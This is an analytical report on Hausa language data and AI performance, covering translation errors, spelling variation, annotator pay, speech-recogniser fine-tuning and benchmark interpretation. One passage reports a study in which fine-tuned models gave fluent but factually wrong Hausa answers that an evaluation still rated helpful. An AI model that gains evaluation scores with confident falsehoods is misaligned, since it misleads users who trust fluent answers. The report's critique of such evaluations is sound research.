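The reviewers corrected far fewer sentences in the test half than in the development half, but changed each of them much more. Such different error rates would be surprising if the same translators produced both halves. The reviewers may have corrected small mistakes in the development half but only the worst sentences in the test half, so fewer corrections may not mean that the test half was cleaner.

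Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that software produced many of the translations. Few sentences exactly matched Google Translate's output, but several contained the same wrong word choices. Planned Parenthood, the US organisation, became *Iyayen Tsararru*, literally "planned parents". Business suits were translated as clothes of one colour; the correction uses *kwat*, a Hausa word borrowed from English. Many sentences also had plain letters instead of Hausa's hooked ones.

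The corrections also have spelling problems. The volunteers were university students and researchers, but two of their published examples contain *akeyi* and *dasu*, which are written *ake yi* and *da su* in standard spelling. Educated native speakers evidently also differ on where to put spaces.

Correcting FLORES does not automatically correct FLEURS, the speech test in which people read FLORES sentences aloud. The speakers read the original wording, so a corrected transcript would no longer match the recording wherever the words had changed. Only corrections to hooked letters, spaces and other spelling could safely carry over. A bad translation does less harm in a speech test, because the recording and the transcript contain the same awkward words.

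### Why competent Hausa writers differ

**Hooked letters and spaces.** To imitate the errors in Hausa tweets, Wali and Nisioi removed spaces with a probability of 0.15 and replaced hooked letters with a probability of 0.02. This suggests that missing spaces are the bigger problem, but the method probably undercounts missing hooks. They found errors by looking for words that were not in a standard word list, which would not catch *ya* written for *ƴa* because *ya* is also a real word.

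Software can repair some of this, but a person would still need to check the results. A native speaker judged 358 of 500 automatic corrections (71.6%) by Wali and Nisioi's best model to be right. An evaluator could instead replace all hooked letters with plain ones before scoring a recogniser. This would stop typing habits from counting as errors, but would also hide real mistakes such as *daidai* for *ɗaiɗai*.

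Ordinary Hausa spelling doesn't mark tone or vowel length, so two transcribers can agree on every letter even if they heard different words. People who label text may have to guess whether a writer praising *baba* in a tweet means a father or a mother.

Hausa is a tonal language, but Adjovi and colleagues call it non-tonal and partly attribute its better transcripts to simpler sounds than those of Fongbe, a tonal language of Benin whose transcripts scored only 36.5. A better explanation is that Fongbe spelling marks tone, which software can get wrong, and Hausa spelling does not.

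In Sokoto, many speakers say *hwaɗi* where standard Hausa, based on the Kano dialect, has *faɗi*, "fall". If a speaker reads the prompt *faɗi* as *hwaɗi*, one checker may hear a normal regional pronunciation and another a mistake. Rejecting the clip would leave speech recognisers with fewer examples of the speech they already recognise least accurately.

Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* that neither Common Voice nor FLEURS specifies which dialects each language covers, so contributors have to decide for themselves. CLEAR Global publishes rejected recordings from TWB Voice, which researchers could use to test whether checkers reject some Hausa dialects more often than others, provided there are enough speakers of each.

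Some of the Hausa recogniser errors that DeRenzi and colleagues examined were only spelling differences, such as *macaroni* and *makaroni* for the same English loanword, or a hooked letter in place of a plain one. In at least one case, the reference transcript was wrong. The researchers call for better instructions for reviewers and more accurate test data.

Spelling differences can greatly affect scores. Lau and colleagues give a Norwegian sentence in which four of the eight words differ between the two written standards, so a perfect transcript in one standard would have a 50% word error rate against the other. Hausa spelling varies less between Niger and Nigeria, but differences in loanwords and spacing, along with missing hooks on letters, can together raise the error rate. A project could avoid many of these false errors by publishing its spelling rules and accepting more than one form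 of common loanwords.

### Do pay rules lower quality?

The published audits and agreement scores for Hausa do not directly show whether piece rates or rejection rules make labels worse. *AfriHate* reports paying annotators more than the minimum wage, but it also trained them and selected tweets in advance, so its high agreement score cannot show what difference the pay made.

Piece rates could encourage people to rush. Suppose a careful reader records 240 sentences an hour with 1% rejected, while a hurried one records 360 with 5% rejected. If the client pays for each accepted sentence, the careful reader is paid for about 238 sentences an hour and the hurried one for 342, so the hurried reader earns about 44% more.

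Stricter rejection could reverse this and make careful reading pay slightly better. If readers are paid for a set of 12 sentences only when all 12 are accepted, the careful reader is paid for about 213 sentences an hour and the hurried one for about 195. But a speaker whose dialect the checker keeps mistaking for bad pronunciation could lose most of their pay and might reasonably give up.

Rejection can also distort judgements about meaning. If a platform refuses to pay for labels that differ from the majority, workers have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to give. Kappa would then go up even if the labels became less accurate.

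A project could test how the method of pay affects transcripts by giving the same 200 Hausa clips to two randomly chosen groups of transcribers and paying one group by the hour and the other by the clip. Checkers would then compare the transcripts without knowing which group produced them.

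## What more Hausa data does for speech recognition

Fine-tuning on NaijaVoices cut the Hausa word error rate of Whisper small, one of OpenAI's smaller speech recognisers, from 193% to 21% on recordings from the same project. On the FLEURS test set, the rate fell from 171% to 39%. The starting figures exaggerate the gain, but the improvement is real. Other experiments suggest that the first 50 to 100 hours of speech bring most of the improvement. After that, the choice of pre-trained model can matter more than a few hundred more hours of sentences read aloud.

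### The NaijaVoices experiments

Emezue and colleagues fine-tuned three models, each for five passes through the training data, and ran several others without fine-tuning for comparison. Two of the three, XLSR and MMS, are multilingual models from Meta. The table gives word error rates for Hausa.

| Model | Fine-tuned on NaijaVoices | NaijaVoices test | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | no | 193.0% | 170.6% |
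| Whisper small | yes | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Whisper large | no | 106.6% | 144.3% |
| XLSR | no | 100% | 100% |
| XLSR | yes, Hausa only | 50.5% | 54.4% |
| MMS base | no | 100% | 100% |
| MMS base | yes, Hausa only | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| MMS large | no | 48.8% | 25.5% |

Fine-tuned Whisper small did far better than Whisper large without fine-tuning, although the large model is six times the size. Adding Igbo and Yoruba recordings to the Hausa ones helped XLSR slightly but made MMS base about four points worse on the NaijaVoices test.

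The 21% result may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. The NaijaVoices test has only 3.34 hours of speech across three languages. It combines a small random slice of the dataset with all the recordings of 20 speakers kept out of training. Speakers in the random slice may also appear in the training data, which would make their speech easier for the model to recognise. Diack and colleagues measured this effect in WAXAL, where removing all shared speakers raised error rates by two to three points. Sentences could overlap too, because the dataset has nearly three recordings of each sentence on average.

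DeRenzi and colleagues split NaijaVoices more strictly, so that no speaker or sentence appeared in both the training and test sets. They fine-tuned W2v-BERT 2.0, another Meta model, on 500 hours of Hausa and got error rates of 22.5% on their NaijaVoices test and 26.9% on FLEURS. Whisper small was 12 points worse than W2v-BERT on FLEURS but slightly better on NaijaVoices. Overlap between the training and test data in the original NaijaVoices split could partly explain this reversal. The stricter result still shows that error rates in the low twenties are achievable.

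### Where the 76% improvement comes from

Emezue and colleagues' headline result is an average improvement of 75.86% for Whisper, 52.06% for MMS and 42.33% for XLSR, across three languages and both test sets. They calculate it as:

relative improvement = (WER before − WER after) / WER before

For Whisper small, the average error rate fell from 225.47% to 54.43%. Rates as high as the first figure often come from a model getting stuck in a loop. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Soga, a Ugandan language, where a Whisper model transcribed the start of a clip correctly and then repeated "emiti" more than 100 times.

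A program that wrote nothing would have a word error rate of 100%, because every word would count as a deletion. By the formula above, that would be a 56% improvement on Whisper small. Measured from that 100% baseline, fine-tuning Whisper small brought an improvement of 46%, not 76%.

The MMS and XLSR models start from an error rate of exactly 100% for a different reason. Meta trained these versions on audio without transcripts, so they cannot write text until someone fine-tunes them. Elmadany and colleagues' inventory likewise lists Hausa transcription as a feature of Whisper and the large MMS model, but lists XLSR only as pre-trained on Hausa audio. The gains of 52% and 42% are 100 minus the final error rate.

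MMS large is a more useful comparison because it can already transcribe Hausa. The fine-tuned MMS base beat it by five points on the NaijaVoices test but was 22 points worse on FLEURS.

Relative gains can even rank models in the wrong order. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each of WAXAL's 19 speech-recognition languages, none of them Hausa, and repeated each run at least three times:

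| Model | Average WER before | Average WER after | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 122.5% | 51.2% | 58% |
| Gemma 3n | 98.1% | 43.4% | 56% |
| MMS large | 51.2% | 42.3% | 17% |

MMS improved least but ended with the lowest error rate. Its 17% improvement is slightly understated because the "before" average leaves out two languages that MMS did not yet support, while the "after" average includes them. Across the 17 languages in both averages, the improvement is 22%.

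### Hausa recordings and multilingual pre-training

MMS large had an error rate of 25.5% on FLEURS without any NaijaVoices data, but Diack and colleagues point out that Meta trained the released model on FLEURS's training recordings. On the NaijaVoices test, which came from a project Meta had not used, its error rate was nearly twice as high. Each model did best on the test that most resembled its training data, so the FLEURS result is weak evidence that large multilingual models make local recording projects unnecessary.

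DeRenzi and colleagues fine-tuned MMS large on 500 hours of NaijaVoices Hausa. Its error rate on their NaijaVoices test was 34.9%, well below the 48.8% that Emezue and colleagues found without fine-tuning. On FLEURS it was 29.1%, slightly worse than the original model's 25.5%. The two teams used different NaijaVoices splits and may have scored spelling differently, so the comparison is rough, but local data appears to have improved the model on local sentences while making it slightly worse on FLEURS.

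The quality of the pre-trained model can outweigh a large difference in the amount of Hausa data. Meta trained W2v-BERT 2.0 on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled audio, some of it Hausa. After fine-tuning on 100 hours of NaijaVoices, it scored 30.2% on FLEURS, nine points better than Whisper small with about six times as much Hausa data. W2v-BERT still needed those 100 hours, because pre-training on unlabelled audio had not taught it to transcribe.

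Recordings in other African languages are a poor substitute for recordings in the target language. For each of seven WAXAL languages, Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Meta's Omnilingual ASR on the other 18 and tested it on the one left out. Each time, the error rate was higher than before fine-tuning, by 6 to 47 percentage points. For Malagasy, it rose from 28.5% to 75.5%, whereas training on Malagasy itself lowered it to 11.7%. A much larger version of the model, given ten transcribed Malagasy clips as examples, reached 26.9%.

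Fine-tuning on a language's own data did not always help either. For Lingala, MMS large had an error rate of 29.5% without training on WAXAL, slightly better than the best fine-tuned model at 30.1%. Olufemi and colleagues suggest that some languages are better represented in the original training data.

### Why scores change with the test set

NaijaVoices sentences are short and mostly about Nigerian life, while FLEURS's translated sentences have more foreign names. The microphones, speakers and spelling habits also differ. A recogniser learns both how words sound and which words tend to occur together, so unfamiliar vocabulary is harder to recognise on both counts.

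A test set from another source can also be easier. DeRenzi and colleagues' 500-hour model did better on Common Voice (17.9%) than on recordings from NaijaVoices, its own training source (22.5%). The same model would look better if a project published only its Common Voice score than if it published only its FLEURS score.

Diack and colleagues measured the effect more cleanly by fine-tuning MMS large separately on WAXAL's picture descriptions and FLEURS's read sentences, then testing both versions on both datasets in six languages. On WAXAL, the version trained on FLEURS did about seven points worse than the one trained on WAXAL, and on FLEURS, the version trained on WAXAL did about six points worse. Similarly, Olufemi and colleagues found that Omnilingual ASR's average error rate on FLEURS rose from 36.7% to 42.0% after fine-tuning on WAXAL.

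Models that start out very weak usually improve on every test. Training on WAXAL cut Whisper large-v3's average error rate on FLEURS from 104.7% to 59.0%. It also improved MMS large on Common Voice in both languages where a comparison is possible.

The drop can be much larger with real-world audio. Adjovi and colleagues measured a 9.5% error rate for the Fongbe recogniser on read sentences from the same collection as its training data, but native speakers gave its YouTube transcripts only 36.5 out of 100. Almost all public Hausa speech data is read aloud, so a 22% error rate on read sentences is weak evidence of how well a recogniser would handle phone calls or market conversations.

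### How many hours are enough

DeRenzi and colleagues trained W2v-BERT 2.0 on three different amounts of real Hausa speech:

| Hours of Hausa | NaijaVoices test | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.1% | 30.2% | 19.5% |
| 250 | 23.0% | 27.8% | 19.0% |
| 500 | 22.5% | 26.9% | 17.9% |

Increasing the training data from 100 to 500 hours reduced the error rate by only 1.6 percentage points on NaijaVoices and Common Voice and by 3.3 points on FLEURS. At an estimated cost of about $345 per hour, the extra 400 hours cost nearly $140,000. MMS large did not improve on NaijaVoices, where its error rate was 34.7% with 50 hours of data and 34.9% with 500.

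The best evidence on larger amounts is from Kinyarwanda. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on up to 1,400 hours and tested every version on the same 1,000 recordings:

| Hours | 0 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 44.4% | 47.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.1% |

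Training on one hour of Hausa speech made the model slightly worse, but training on 50 hours cut its error rate by nearly three quarters. The last 900 hours, more than all the publicly available transcribed Hausa speech, lowered the error rate by only 1.1 points. The recordings had little background noise, so noisier speech might need more data.

Fifty hours is not a general rule. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 13 African languages, again without Hausa. Some curves flattened early and others kept falling:

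| Language and model | 50 hours | 100 hours | 200 hours | 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, XLSR | 26.4% | 23.6% | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| Swahili, MMS large | 21.6% | 21.4% | 21.0% | 20.9% |
| Luganda, Whisper small | 30.1% | 24.9% | 20.5% | – |
| Akan, W2v-BERT | 30.0% | 30.3% | – | – |

Adding the same Swahili recordings cut XLSR's error rate by more than half but barely changed that of MMS. MMS also improved little with more Hausa data, but the Swahili results suggest that this can be a limit of the model even when the data has more to offer. A team that tested only MMS might wrongly conclude that it could stop recording.

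The type of speech also matters. Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, all with read speech, fell below 10% within 50 hours on most models. Akan and Bemba, with conversational speech, were still at about 28% or higher after 100 hours.

Hausa doesn't fit this pattern, since NaijaVoices is read speech but the error rate on it levels off above 20%. Inconsistent spelling could be part of the reason. A native speaker reviewed 20 of the Hausa errors in DeRenzi and colleagues' study and counted none as a real mistake by the recogniser; in four cases, the reference transcript was wrong. These 20 errors came from words that the model always missed, so the sample exaggerates the problem. But the 500-hour model got only 5.7% of characters wrong on NaijaVoices, against 22.5% of words, which suggests that many of the wrong words were nearly right. Recording more sentences with the same inconsistent spelling would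 not fix this.

Akera and colleagues make a similar argument about Kikuyu, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They attribute 38.6% of the worst results to noisy reference transcripts. A program assigned that label, and it labelled any very short transcript with a high error rate as noisy. A correct two-word transcript could therefore be labelled noisy because the recogniser misheard the sentence.

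### Written text as a supplement

Ordinary text can sometimes do more than extra recordings. Nahabwe and colleagues trained a simple language model, which estimates how likely a word is after the previous four, on 9.2 million words of Luganda. They then combined its score with the recogniser's. In its basic form, the method picks the words with the highest total of:

log P(words given the audio) + λ × log P(words)

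The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, the second measures how plausible they are as Luganda, and λ sets the weight of the second. For W2v-BERT with 100 hours of Luganda speech, adding the language model cut the error rate from 41.8% to 19.0%. Doubling the speech to 200 hours without the language model cut it only to 39.8%.

The method can increase errors when the text doesn't resemble the speech. In Bemba, it raised XLSR's error rate from 49.6% to 60.7% with 20 hours of training speech, probably because the recordings were conversational and the text was not.

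Hausa has enough text to try this, since GlobalPhone's eight million words from websites are close in size to the Luganda collection. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* applies the same idea to medical Hausa, where recordings are particularly scarce.

### Synthetic speech

DeRenzi and colleagues tested whether computer-generated speech could replace some of the human recordings. For Hausa, they made the speech from 674,000 sentences generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, using two speech synthesisers, XTTS and YourTTS, and added background noise. A Hausa linguist gave samples of the text an average of 5.7 out of 7 for readability but judged only 59% of the sentences grammatical. XTTS tended to add or drop words, so the team discarded about 27% of its audio.

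They report that 250 real hours plus 250 synthetic ones matched 500 real hours. This is roughly true, but 250 real hours alone came close to the same result. A better test of the synthetic speech is how much it changed the error rate when the real hours stayed the same:

| Real + synthetic hours | Synthesiser | NaijaVoices test | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 400 | XTTS | +0.5 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
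| 100 + 400 | YourTTS | +3.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 250 + 250 | XTTS | −0.1 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| 250 + 250 | YourTTS | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The figures are changes in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer errors. Most of the changes could be chance, since a different sample of test clips could easily shift a FLEURS or Common Voice score by nearly a point. The clearest effect came from adding 400 hours of YourTTS speech, which made the 100-hour model 3.3 points worse on NaijaVoices. Native speakers had found YourTTS easier to understand than XTTS, so synthetic speech that is easy to understand is not necessarily good training data.

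The best scores on all three tests came from models trained on 579 real hours plus 450 or 993 synthetic ones. DeRenzi and colleagues did not train a model on the 579 real hours alone, so it is unclear how much the synthetic speech contributed. Adding 450 synthetic hours to 50 real ones raised MMS large's error rate on NaijaVoices from 34.7% to 40.4%, compared with 34.9% for 500 real hours.

The evidence is mixed on whether synthetic speech helps most where real speech is scarce. Chichewa, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, had 34 hours of real speech, and adding 68 synthetic hours cut its error rate by about 6% on both tests. Dholuo had 19 hours of real speech, and adding an equal amount of synthetic speech reduced its error rate from 30.7% to 28.8% on Common Voice but made no difference on FLEURS.

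The method also needs a language model that can write the target language. When DeRenzi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for Kanuri text, the lead reviewer found that it had produced good Hausa instead. Three of the ten Kanuri reviewers had still scored GPT-4o highest of the four models.

Using only male synthetic voices does not seem to have disadvantaged women. On the NaijaVoices test, the models averaged 1.8 points worse for men. FLEURS does not allow a reliable comparison because only one of its 621 Hausa test clips has a male speaker.

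### Unlabelled audio and automatic transcripts

Radio stations and YouTube channels produce far more speech than anyone will ever transcribe. Developers can use it in pre-training, where a program hides part of a recording and learns to predict the hidden part from the rest. This requires no transcripts, so W2v-BERT could use 4.5 million hours of speech. *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (2026), a study of speech recognition for Nigerian languages, points out the limits of this approach. It reports that AfriHuBERT, which was pre-trained on African speech including Hausa, still did worse on the Nigerian languages than on others.

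A developer can also use pseudo-labelling, which means fine-tuning a recogniser on a small set of human transcripts, using it to transcribe more audio, and training on the result. *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* lists ways to improve the automatic transcripts, such as dropping those with low confidence scores. *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR* (2026) notes that success depends on the quality of the first model, because poor transcripts can teach the next one systematic errors. For example, if the first Hausa model always wrote *ya* for *ƴa*, the next model would learn to do the same.

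A huge speech collection may be of little use without reliable transcripts. Imam and colleagues describe more than 22,000 hours of Kinyarwanda from YouTube, much of it unused because it is unlabelled. WAXAL's 11,760 hours of untranscribed speech could be a good test of pseudo-labelling, since the project also has human transcripts in those languages.

Adjovi and colleagues used automatic transcription to produce written Hausa for training language models. They catalogued 1,130 Hausa videos and processed about 20.6 hours of news, music and cultural programmes. They used a version of Whisper small that Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics had fine-tuned for Hausa. In early trials, ordinary Whisper had often mistaken Hausa songs and religious programmes for Arabic.

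Native speakers judged 60% of the sampled Hausa segments acceptable, and rated news higher than music. Adjovi and colleagues conclude that the method is viable for Hausa with modest correction, but this seems optimistic. Someone has to find the unacceptable 40%, and the software's own confidence scores may not help much. In Fongbe, 81% of segments scored above 0.7, but people judged only 20% acceptable. The study also did not train a language model on the Hausa transcripts, so it cannot show whether they are good enough for their intended purpose.

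Speech also yields a modest amount of text. At 130 words a minute, an hour of continuous speech contains about 7,800 words, so matching the eight million words that GlobalPhone took from websites would take roughly 1,000 hours. YouTube's main advantage is that it has spoken Hausa, which news websites lack.

### What this means for data workers

Demand for people to read general Hausa sentences aloud will probably fall. NaijaVoices already provides 605 hours, and another few hundred of the same kind would improve current models by a point or two at most. Synthetic speech is a weak substitute, but it is cheap enough that some developers will use it anyway. It also needs far fewer people. DeRenzi and colleagues used one linguist and two other native speakers to judge their synthetic Hausa, while NaijaVoices needed more than 1,900 Hausa writers and speakers.

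Transcribers of spontaneous speech have better prospects. Public data is scarcest, and automatic transcripts are least reliable, for conversations, phone calls and speech that mixes Hausa and English. Test sets also need careful human transcription, because a developer cannot measure a two-point improvement if more than 2% of the reference words are in dispute.

Much of this transcription work may become correcting automatic drafts. Audio Bee advertises $37 per audio hour. If an hour of audio takes six hours to transcribe and a good draft halves that time, a transcriber's pay would double to about $12 an hour. Clients might then lower the rate, though, and fixing a poor draft could take longer than transcribing from scratch.

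The experiments also give funders a reason to put new money into other languages. DeRenzi and colleagues estimate that the money needed to expand Hausa data from 100 to 500 hours would pay for 50 hours in each of eight languages. Shuwa Arabic, which has only about 15 hours from CLEAR Global's pilot, would probably gain far more from 50 hours than Hausa would from 400. The paid recording work would also go to Shuwa Arabic speakers rather than Hausa speakers.

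## How well finished models serve Hausa speakers

In the latest tests, the best released speech recognisers had word error rates of about 19% on mostly read Hausa, 27% on spontaneous Hausa and 32% on Hausa mixed with English. Leading systems often have error rates below 5% on standard English tests. Chatbots handle written Hausa much better than a widely repeated claim about ChatGPT suggests, although some give fluent answers that are factually wrong. Few tests report results by gender, age or dialect, so it is hard to say which Hausa speakers the errors affect most.

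### The claim that ChatGPT recognises 10–20% of Hausa sentences

The claim spread in 2025 after appearing in a *Nature* article. Human Progress quotes the passage, which gives the 10–20% figure without naming a study. The passage also puts 94 million Hausa speakers in Nigeria, although that is Ethnologue's worldwide total.

Other outlets changed the claim as they repeated it. Semafor replaced "sentences" with "requests", which implied that ChatGPT failed to understand most questions in Hausa. Second Eye Africa attributed the figure to "a recent study published in Nature". TRT World's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* (2025) extended the figure to Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Somali.

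The most likely source is an experiment by Chen, Adebara and colleagues in *Fumbling in Babel* (2023). They gave the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentences in 670 languages and asked the models only to name each language, not to translate the sentences or answer questions about them. Ife Adebara, the second author, also co-leads the Nigerian part of African Next Voices, the project that the *Nature* article covered. This makes the link plausible but doesn't prove it.

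Each language had only 15 test sentences, so 10–20% would mean that the model named Hausa correctly two or three times. But the figure may not be a share of sentences at all. Chen and colleagues sort languages into ranges by F1 score, which also counts false alarms:

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + W)

For Hausa, C is the number of Hausa sentences the model identified correctly, M is the number it missed, and W is the number of sentences in other languages that it misidentified as Hausa. GPT-4 identified all 15 English sentences correctly, but its F1 score for English was only 76.9% because, according to the formula, it also misidentified nine sentences in other languages as English.

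GPT-4 could therefore have recognised all 15 Hausa sentences and still scored 20%, if it had also labelled 120 other sentences as Hausa. This is possible because the test had 7,755 sentences in African languages and GPT-4 identified few of them correctly. For example, it often labelled other African languages with accent marks as Yoruba. Chen and colleagues do not discuss Hausa separately, so it is unclear which kind of error lowered the Hausa score.

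The models also did much better when given a list of answers to choose from. Across all 670 languages, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 28% to 66% when the prompt listed about ten possible languages. Some of that gain would come from lucky guesses.

The Hausa score, whatever its exact value, is very weak evidence of how well ChatGPT answers questions in Hausa today. Chen and colleagues warn that skill at identifying a language does not necessarily carry over to harder tasks, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. GPT-4o, a later model, wrote the Hausa text for the synthetic-speech experiment described earlier. Much of that text was ungrammatical, but a model that failed to recognise most Hausa would be very unlikely to have written it.

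### Written Hausa

AfroBench-Lite tests language models in 14 African languages on seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results for several models. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1 did fairly well, but every model scored higher in English than on average in the African languages. A separate comparison of how well GPT-4o understood African languages placed Hausa and Zulu in the middle and Wolof among the weakest.

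Newer models have replaced all three, so these results probably understate what the best chatbots can now do in Hausa. The results also come mostly from tasks with a short, fixed answer. A model can pick the right option in a Hausa reading test and still write bad Hausa or invent facts when a user asks an open question.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, reports how several versions of a model answered the question *Mene DAHU?* ("What is dahu?"). Dahu is a Hausa food made from millet. The original model answered almost entirely in Chinese. After further training on example answers, one version replied in Hausa about organisations connected with human beings, and another about protecting animals.

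The evaluation rated both Hausa answers helpful and high in quality, although both were wrong. An answer that gave the wrong name for the emir of Kano got the same ratings because it was fluent and direct. Training could therefore raise a model's score on this evaluation without making its answers more accurate. It could even make the model more misleading, since a Hausa speaker would immediately notice an answer in Chinese but might believe a confident but wrong one in Hausa.

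*NaijaFacts* (2026) is a framework for determining whether a model that gets a fact about Nigeria wrong lacks the fact or failed to understand the question. If a model can explain dahu in English but not in Hausa, more Hausa training may be enough. If it fails in both languages, someone needs to add the missing knowledge.

### Speech recognition

In *AfriVox-v2*, Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026) compared five speech recognisers on an older set of mostly read speech and a new set of spontaneous speech. All three work for Intron, the Nigerian company that makes Sahara, one of the five recognisers, so the Sahara scores come from its developer. The table gives word error rates for Hausa.

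| System | Mostly read | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Sahara-v2 (developer's own test) | 18.7% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 26.9% |
| Omnilingual, largest version | 25.0% | 50.2% |
| Omnilingual, middle version | 30.2% | 36.6% |
| Omnilingual, smallest version | 40.3% | 40.1% |

Sahara clearly led on read Hausa, but Gemini did slightly better on spontaneous speech. Averages across many languages are a poor basis for choosing a Hausa recogniser. Awobade and colleagues conclude that Gemini consistently lags behind dedicated speech models, but it beat all of them on spontaneous Hausa. They also find that larger versions of Omnilingual, Meta's recogniser, do better on average, but the largest version did worst of all on spontaneous Hausa, and they do not explain why.

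Intron's way of cleaning the test data may also have favoured its own product. The team looked for clips on which its best-performing model had unusually high error rates, listened to them, and removed those with bad audio or the wrong transcript. If that model was Sahara, the team would have found the faulty clips that raised Sahara's error rate but missed some that raised only its competitors' rates. The team removed about 10% of the clips, so this could matter when two systems are less than two points apart.

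### Hausa mixed with English

Intron's second benchmark, *AfriSwitch*, has five hours of Hausa mixed with English from YouTube and podcasts. Speakers change language about once every three seconds. The test covers newer systems:

| System | Hausa | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Sahara V2.5 (developer's own test) | 31.8% | 35.9% |
| Omnilingual, version with a language model | 39.3% | 51.5% |
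| ElevenLabs | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 | 45.4% | 55.1% |
| Sahara V2 (developer's own test) | 45.6% | 59.9% |

Sahara V2's error rate was 17 points higher here than on the spontaneous Hausa in *AfriVox-v2*. Mixing languages probably accounts for much of the difference, although the recordings and scoring rules also differ.

Training on mixed speech is a better explanation for the success of Sahara V2.5 than training aimed at Africa, which is the Intron team's explanation. Sahara V2 also had training aimed at Africa, and it came last, whereas the new version was meant for mixed speech. *Intron's Sahara v2.5 Handles Mid-Sentence Language Switching* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the August release added support for people who switch between English and an African language.

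The researchers made the test easier by telling every system the main language of each clip, which a telephone service would often have to work out for itself. But they marked strictly, counting missing accents and special letters as errors. They also wrote rules for each language that accept variant spellings of the same word, so fewer of the Hausa errors should be mere differences in spelling. Intron has not published these rules, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores exactly.

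A low error rate can also hide the loss of all the English. English makes up roughly 13% of the words in the Hausa clips, so a recogniser that transcribed the Hausa perfectly but dropped every English word would have an error rate of only about 13%, far better than any system in the table. Omnilingual made a similar error in a Swahili clip about a building job. It left out "plaster work" all three times, so the transcript was fluent but no longer included the name of the work.

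Error rates can be much lower on read speech. ElevenLabs' product page *Free Hausa Speech to Text Transcription* gives the company's own score for its first Scribe model, a 21.9% error rate on the Hausa part of FLEURS. In *AfriSwitch*, the company's service had nearly twice that error rate.

Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard*, from a laboratory in Nairobi, provides a comparison from outside Intron. It covers 61 African languages and 53 models, and reports character error rates, word error rates and speed. It draws on public collections of read, conversational and broadcast speech, according to Microsoft's *PazaBench*. Microsoft has its own recognisers for six Kenyan languages but none specifically for Hausa, so it has less to gain from the Hausa results than Intron does. Models trained on the same public collections still have an advantage. The leaderboard also ranks model families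 by their average across languages, but the Hausa scores are a better guide for a Hausa developer.

### Models built for Nigerian languages

N-ATLaS, from the Nigerian company Awarri, is an open language model with separate speech models for different languages. *NaijaFacts* describes the language model as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The N-ATLaS language model supports English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. According to its documentation, it was trained on about 200,000 examples of instructions and answers for each of the three Nigerian languages.

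*Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports that only 8% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3 was in languages other than English. Hausa would have been a tiny part of that 8%. Instruction examples can teach a model to reply in Hausa, but 200,000 of them cannot cover everything people in Kano might ask about.

There is little evidence on how well N-ATLaS works in Hausa. The best evidence comes from a Hausa speech recogniser that is probably related to N-ATLaS, from Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Native speakers rated its YouTube transcripts at 57.4 out of 100.

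Judging finished models is becoming a kind of data work. In *Native-speaker eval data for N-ATLAS in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, and Pidgin*, a sales pitch posted on the N-ATLaS page, Ferguson offers to supply Awarri with native speakers' ratings of fluency and cultural correctness. Ferguson's company, Boltwork, pays its raters in Bitcoin to avoid problems with bank payments and identity checks. It reports that they answered about 92% of hidden check questions correctly in a pilot. The message contains no test results for N-ATLaS.

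Intron's Sahara V2.5 is supported by better evidence, but both benchmarks that include Sahara come from Intron. The release also added synthetic voices in Hausa and Igbo. Word error rates on Hausa recordings don't measure the quality of those voices, which native speakers would have to judge by listening.

Spitch, another Nigerian company, sells Hausa speech recognition and synthesis. Neither of Intron's benchmarks includes Spitch or N-ATLaS, so their results cannot show which of the three Nigerian developers has the best Hausa recogniser. *Where Are We?* (2025) offers a leaderboard of language models that covers 517 African languages. The leaderboard is called Sahara but is unrelated to Intron's product of the same name. It includes only models that anyone can download, which excludes purely commercial services.

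A clinic or radio station choosing between these products would do better to record a few dozen of its own callers, with their consent, have two people transcribe the recordings independently, and run every product on the same clips. This would take a few days' work and give a better measure of how well each product transcribes its callers than an average score on podcasts.

### Differences between groups of speakers

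A recogniser is unfair in the sense used here if it makes more errors for one group of speakers than for another. An invented example shows how the overall score can hide this:

| Speakers | Words spoken | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kano dialect | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Sokoto dialect | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |

The overall word error rate of 22% is close to the 20% rate for Kano speakers, but the rate for Sokoto speakers is 40%. Suppose the developer then adds more recordings from Kano and cuts the error rate there to 15%. The overall rate would fall to 17.5% even though the Sokoto rate stayed at 40%, and the gap between the dialects would grow from 20 points to 25.

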